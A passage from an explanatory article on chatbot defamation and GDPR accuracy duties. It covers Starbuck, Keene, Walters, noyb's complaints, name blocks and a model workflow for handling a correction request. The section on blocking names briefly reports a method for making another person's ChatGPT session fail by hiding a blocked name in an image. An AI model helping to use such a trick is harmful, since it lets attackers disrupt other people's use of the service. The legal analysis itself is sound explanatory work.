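Wolf River's case may be a better test of damages. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes it as considerably stronger than some earlier cases, because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial losses. One customer allegedly canceled a $150,000 contract after reading the summary, and the company claims losses of $24.7 million for 2024. In its January ruling, the court decided only that Google had missed the deadline for moving the case to federal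 court.

The Munich court has gone furthest, though only in a preliminary ruling. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the court found that the summary had confused the publishers with other companies and ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the court refused to limit the order to Germany. Google says the case concerns narrow, specific errors.

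K.'s case would differ from these disputes because a news site really did make the claim. Some US states protect publishers that repeat a report from a reputable news agency without any reason to doubt it, and a developer might argue for similar protection. A developer is less likely to benefit from Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people write. Discussing Starbuck's case in *Can AI Libel You?*, Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The model would be writing its own sentence about K., rather than linking to someone else's report as a search engine does.

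### What notice changes

A developer usually knows nothing about any particular sentence among the billions its models produce. Once K. sends the developer the retraction, it can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the report.

This matters most in US cases about public figures, who have to prove "actual malice". That means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with ill will. Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence. Either standard could apply to K., because the stricter one also covers public officials, and a port official accused of fraud at work might count as one.

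Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, bases much of his lawsuit against Google on the notice he gave the company. He complained publicly about its chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit date from 14 August or later. Adams (2026), ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted that these notices could help prove actual malice if the people responsible for the output knew of the falsehoods and did nothing.

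That is far from a finding that they did. Adams had not seen the letters to the legal department and did not know which statements they identified. Under Delaware's rules, Starbuck's allegations only had to be possible at this stage, not probable. Google's AI allegedly told Starbuck that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to damage people like him. Adams even allowed for the possibility that both claims were true, though the AI could easily have invented them. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence about what particular people at Google knew.

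Keene now makes a similar argument. He says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received an apology each time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint alleges that the life sentence reappeared in a summary on 15 June 2026, and that later summaries called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The allegations are unproven, and Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny published on 15 October. But if they are accurate, blocking the exact sentences from 2025 would not have stopped the newer ones.

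A person who sues over a false statement can hurt their own case by not giving the defendant notice. Walters could not seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Even after giving notice, K. may have trouble proving harm. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) points out that English law requires serious harm to a person's reputation, which is hard to show if one user saw the statement and didn't believe it. Each chatbot answer about K. may go to a single person whom K. never meets. K. should therefore save the answer, the question, the date and the product name before complaining.

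### Accuracy duties in EU law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), K. could also ask for a correction without having to prove malice or a damaged reputation. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable living person. Article 5 requires organizations to keep such information accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected and incomplete information completed. The right to completion suits a record that mentions an arrest but omits the acquittal. Under Article 18, a person can also ask an organization to restrict its use of disputed information while it checks the facts. Article 12 normally allows one month for a reply, with up to two more for complex requests.

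Two rulings on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice suggest how these duties might apply to chatbots. *GC and Others* (2019) concerned links to reports of criminal proceedings. The court held that even when a search engine may keep such links, it must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, at the latest when the person asks. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the court held that people who ask for the removal of inaccurate results need to supply only the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and don't need a court judgment first. The search engine must remove the link if this evidence shows that a significant part of the content is manifestly inaccurate. The news site's own retraction should be enough for K.

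The Vienna-based privacy organization noyb has tested these duties with two complaints about ChatGPT. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also block other information about the person.

noyb's second complaint, made to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, concerned a much more serious claim. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer after it gained web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. Both complaints concern invented claims, and no decision on either was known by the end of 2025.

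European regulators have been less willing than the court in Walters to accept warnings as a defense. A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in a 2024 report on ChatGPT that telling users about possible errors helps but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

An answer about K. is clearly information about K. Regulators disagree about whether the same is true of the weights that produced it.

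In a discussion paper published in July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. In its view, the weights hold relationships between fragments of words, not information about identifiable people. People could still use their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024*, published that December, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, through either a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators are left to judge this for each model. A model that usually answers "Who is K.?" with the false arrest, even when offline, would have difficulty meeting this standard.

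The disagreement affects what K. can demand. If only the answers contain personal data, a filter that reliably stops the false claim may be enough. If the weights contain it too, K. can argue that the developer has to repair or replace the model. This matters most for open models, because a filter on the developer's website doesn't affect the copies people have downloaded.

### What blocking a name costs

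Developers have often responded to complaints by blocking answers. After Hood complained, OpenAI changed what newer versions of ChatGPT said about him, while an older version showed an error message when users asked about him. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write one of several names, including Hood's and that of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged another of the names, David Mayer, by mistake.

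A block like this affects everyone with the same name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student named David Mayer. It also described how someone could hide the name in an image to make another person's ChatGPT session fail.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions a month that contain K.'s name, 100 about K. and 900 about namesakes. If the chatbot repeats the false arrest in 34% of its answers about K., as in the earlier search example, a name block prevents 34 false answers but also stops the other 966. A narrower filter would check each draft answer and stop it only if it asserts that K. committed fraud or that police arrested K. If this filter catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, it prevents about 31 false answers and stops about 19 sound ones.

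The narrower filter has to distinguish sentences by their meaning. A keyword filter for "K." and "arrest" would block the sentence "The report that police arrested K. was false." It would keep journalists from getting help with an article about the retraction, and it could block a true report about the arrest of someone else with the same name. Neither a name block nor a keyword filter would catch a question about "the port official whom police arrested that month" if the answer left out K.'s name.

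Companies now have more formal ways to receive removal requests and complaints. According to 蕃新聞, anyone can ask OpenAI through its privacy portal to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, with or without an account. They must explain what is inaccurate and provide identification. OpenAI reviews each request and may refuse it. A removal does not affect other websites or search engines. Google takes reports through feedback buttons under its AI summaries and has a separate route for legal complaints.

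### Handling K.'s complaint

Suppose K. complains on day 60 that a chatbot has repeated the false report. The intake form should ask for the exact question and answer, the date, the product, the sentence K. disputes and any evidence against it. It should also ask for enough detail to distinguish K. from namesakes, such as an employer and a city, but request identity documents only if there is real doubt about who is complaining. The developer should record the date and immediately send the complaint to people who can change the product. Doing so can avoid the argument Google and Starbuck are now having over whether a notice to the legal department was enough.

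A reviewer then checks the evidence by opening the retraction on the news site itself, because a screenshot is easy to forge, and by looking for later events such as a new charge. The reviewer should count the 400 pages as one source when they all come from one report. The result determines the answer the developer should aim for.

| What the evidence shows | What the chatbot should say if asked | Response to the request |
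|---|---|---|
| The publisher withdrew the report and no arrest took place | The report was false and the site retracted it | Correct the claim |
| Police made an arrest and a court acquitted the person | Both facts, with equal prominence | Complete the account |
| No source ever made the claim | It has no record of an arrest | Remove the invention |
| A court convicted a namesake | Which of the two people the court convicted | Separate the two people |
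| A court convicted the person making the request | The conviction, where it is relevant | Correct any wrong details and usually keep the rest |
| Reliable sources disagree | That the matter is in dispute | Limit the claim while checking continues |

K.'s evidence is clear, so the developer can switch on a narrow filter the same day. The filter should also catch related accusations, such as a claim that K. went to prison, and run in every product that uses the model, including search summaries. If a draft answer contains the claim, the system can replace it with a short checked statement: "A news site reported K.'s arrest and later retracted the report. Police never arrested K." It should do this only when the user has raised the subject. If the user asked about port tariffs, for example, the system should leave the claim out.

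A lasting fix depends on where the error came from. If the claim disappears when the developer turns web search off, the developer needs to link the false report to its retraction in the search system. If the claim remains, the developer can train the model on the corrected account, since unlearning alone often suppresses the claim only in answers to the questions used in training. In both cases, the developer should also remove or correct the false pages in the next model's training text, or K. may have to complain again after the next release.

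The developer has to run the retest with the filter off, or it will measure only the filter. The retest should use the direct and indirect questions from an audit, along with questions about K.'s namesakes and about an official whom a court did convict. If the model passes, the developer can remove the filter and let people ask about K. normally again. The developer should repeat the test for each new model and after each major change to search. Under the GDPR, the developer should tell K. by about day 90 what it has done. It should also tell K. what it cannot fix, such as downloaded copies of an open model, other companies' chatbots and the news pages themselves.

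### Refusing to erase a true report

People who want to hide something true will also use the same form. Suppose M., another port official, asks the developer to remove a two-year-old fraud conviction from the chatbot's answers. M. calls the reports false, but the court's judgment confirms them. The developer should refuse, because the change would make the chatbot's answers wrong.

M. could still ask for erasure on other grounds. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that people can sometimes have search results about them removed even when the information is true, for instance because it is no longer relevant. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception where keeping the information is necessary for freedom of expression and information. The developer therefore has to consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened, whether the person has a public role and whether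 the conviction still stands. The developer would have a strong case for refusing a request about a public official's recent fraud. If the request concerns a private person's minor offense from 20 years ago, the chatbot could leave the offense out of answers to "Who is this?" but still discuss it with someone researching the trial.

A refusal should be specific, and the GDPR requires the developer to give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The developer could tell M., "The court's judgment confirms your fraud conviction. Because the offense was recent and involved your public duties, we will keep the conviction in answers about your work at the port. Our chatbot gave your sentence as five years instead of two, and we have corrected that. You can complain to your data protection authority or go to court." If M. later wins an appeal, the developer will need to reopen the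 request and add the new judgment to the chatbot's answers.
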